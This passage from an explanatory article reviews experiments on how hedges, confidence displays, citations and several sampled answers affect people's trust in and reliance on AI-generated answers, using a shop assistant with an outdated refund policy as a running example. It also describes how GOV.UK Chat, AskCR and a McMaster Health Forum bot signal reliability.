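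Both versions reduced trust and willingness to share the text, and orange alone reduced them more. Li and Aral conclude that showing certainty lowers trust whether it is high or low, but their design doesn't establish that because nobody saw green without orange.

Highlighting didn't appear to make people check more, either. People who saw highlighted text clicked on fewer results and spent less time on them than people who saw the same text without highlighting. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people spent longer on answers with an impersonal hedge (2.23 minutes, compared with 1.84) and searched the internet more often after a first-person one. The tasks may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues' participants had to find a right answer and Li and Aral's only had to rate a text. Li and Aral didn't measure accuracy, so it's unclear whether the loss of trust was helpful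 or harmful.

### Do citations help people find errors?

In Li and Aral's experiment, references increased trust by the same amount whether the links were valid or were broken or invented. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were taken at random from other participants' questions. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, perhaps because an off-topic address is easier to notice than a plausible invented one. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

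Participants inspected the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and they gave those answers lower trust ratings. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answers. The citations didn't link to the chatbot's actual sources, because Ding and colleagues found even the relevant links by searching Google for the finished answer.

Good sources can still help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with two possible answers after reading an AI answer that was either right or wrong. Some of the AI answers came with an explanation, three sources, or both. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

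| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Even with sources, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. People who saw a wrong answer with sources were also more confident in their final choice than people who saw a wrong answer alone (5.43 versus 4.92 on a seven-point scale).

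Whether to show an explanation alongside sources depends on how often the assistant is right. If half of its answers are wrong, these figures imply that people end up with the right answer 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If only 10% are wrong, the rates are 69.2% and 74.2%, because the explanation persuades people to accept more right answers. Adding an explanation therefore makes more sense for a reliable assistant, although it also makes the remaining errors more convincing.

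Sources helped in this experiment because the linked pages could contradict a wrong answer. But a customer who follows the shop's link to the old policy page will find the same 30 days that the assistant gave. A date next to the link would help more than a second link to the same page.

### Showing several answers

Some of the wrong explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were right more often after reading an inconsistent explanation than after a consistent one. Displaying several answers side by side could also expose contradictions.

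An experiment asked 252 people in the US and UK a single question: which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science? Participants gave a first answer, then read one, two or three AI-written passages, each naming either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. They couldn't look anything up.

The researchers counted how many people switched when the passages favoured a different answer from their own. When there was only one passage, or all the passages agreed, 54 of 57 switched, including 18 of the 19 who had been right and read only wrong passages. When two passages agreed and a third differed, 38 of 54 switched. The proportion was about the same whether the majority was right (27 of 38) or wrong (11 of 16). Seeing the passages disagree therefore made people less willing to follow the majority, but it didn't help them tell whether the majority was right.

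Disagreement also lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities. It slightly improved their answers to questions about the passages, but this effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the share of passages that were right. When the researchers used their data to simulate assistants of different accuracy, showing two passages raised scores compared with showing one, while showing three generally lowered them.

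If readers find three passages hard to compare, they need software to summarize ten samples. *RELIC* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that splits the main answer into claims, marks how many other samples support or contradict each one, and lets the user open the relevant sentences. In the interviews that guided the design, one person said that if given ten samples, they would read only three, picked at random.

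Ten people then used RELIC to check text written by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model. On average, they rated its ease of use at 5.7 out of 7 and their own confidence in using it at 4.6. Nine named the marks on doubtful words and the list of alternatives among the most useful parts. One saw that the samples gave different years for an award, all after 2000, and changed "2007" to "2000s". When most samples left out a claim but none contradicted it, some people deleted the claim and others kept it. Cheng and colleagues left the effect on users' decisions to future studies, so the ratings show that people liked the interface but not whether it made them more accurate.

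The shop could use a simpler version of this idea. If seven sampled answers give 14 days and two give 30, the assistant could tell the customer that its sources conflict and show both policy pages with their dates. Unlike "70% agreement", this would give the customer something to check.

### When the signal itself is wrong

Readers respond to displayed confidence even when the score behind it is poor. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the phrase "I am sure" made readers more confident, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to the model's actual confidence. Displaying high agreement on the outdated "30 days" would give the customer less reason to check the date.

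Kim and colleagues' hedges were also unrelated to whether the answers were right, yet first-person hedges improved people's accuracy. This happened because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a random hedge was as likely to fall on a wrong answer as on a right one. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, nine out of ten random hedges fall on right answers. Based on the percentages from that experiment, a first-person hedge would then lower people's accuracy on the hedged answers by about 1.9 percentage points, and an impersonal one by about 9.

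Kim and colleagues' data show little sign that people take the absence of a warning as a guarantee. When the AI was wrong and its answer had no hedge, people in the impersonal group were right 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. But each person saw only eight AI answers. Customers who use an assistant for months and find its unmarked answers reliable may stop checking them.

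### What deployed assistants do

GOV.UK Chat is a RAG assistant that answers questions from the UK government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the assistant's design at the time it was about to open to all users of the GOV.UK app. The assistant cites the pages it uses. If it can't find a complete answer, it gives a partial one that points to the most relevant guidance, and it can decline out-of-scope questions. Separate checks block inappropriate questions and validate each response before the user sees it.

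The May 2026 account doesn't mention showing users a confidence score or comparing several answers to a user's question. One of the team's six evaluation criteria is "reliability", which includes giving consistent answers, so consistency is something to test during development rather than a warning attached to an individual answer. The account gives no figures for how often the checks catch bad responses or block good ones.

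Agreement between answers can't show that their source is out of date. The Government Digital Service addresses this problem by filtering its documents to favour authoritative, up-to-date pages and using a second ranking step to move current content up the list. A similar filter could keep the shop's old refund page out of the prompt if the pages have reliable dates.

AskCR, an experimental shopping assistant, draws on product articles and test data from the US organization Consumer Reports. In user tests, people often didn't know which sources it could use and disliked the canned replies to questions outside its scope. Consumer Reports' *CR AI Fellow* describes a prototype pop-up that explains steps such as rewording the query, searching the articles and reordering the results. This could help a customer notice that the assistant had searched for the wrong thing, but it doesn't estimate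 whether the answer is right.

McMaster Health Forum's *Confidence and caveats* takes the simplest approach, telling early users of the forum's AI bot to lower their confidence in its responses, which may contain invented resources or statements unsupported by its documents. The warning is the same for every response, so as a confidence score it would have an AUROC of 0.5. Neither of these accounts mentions answer agreement or reports the accuracy of a confidence signal, though any of the three organizations may run checks it hasn't described.
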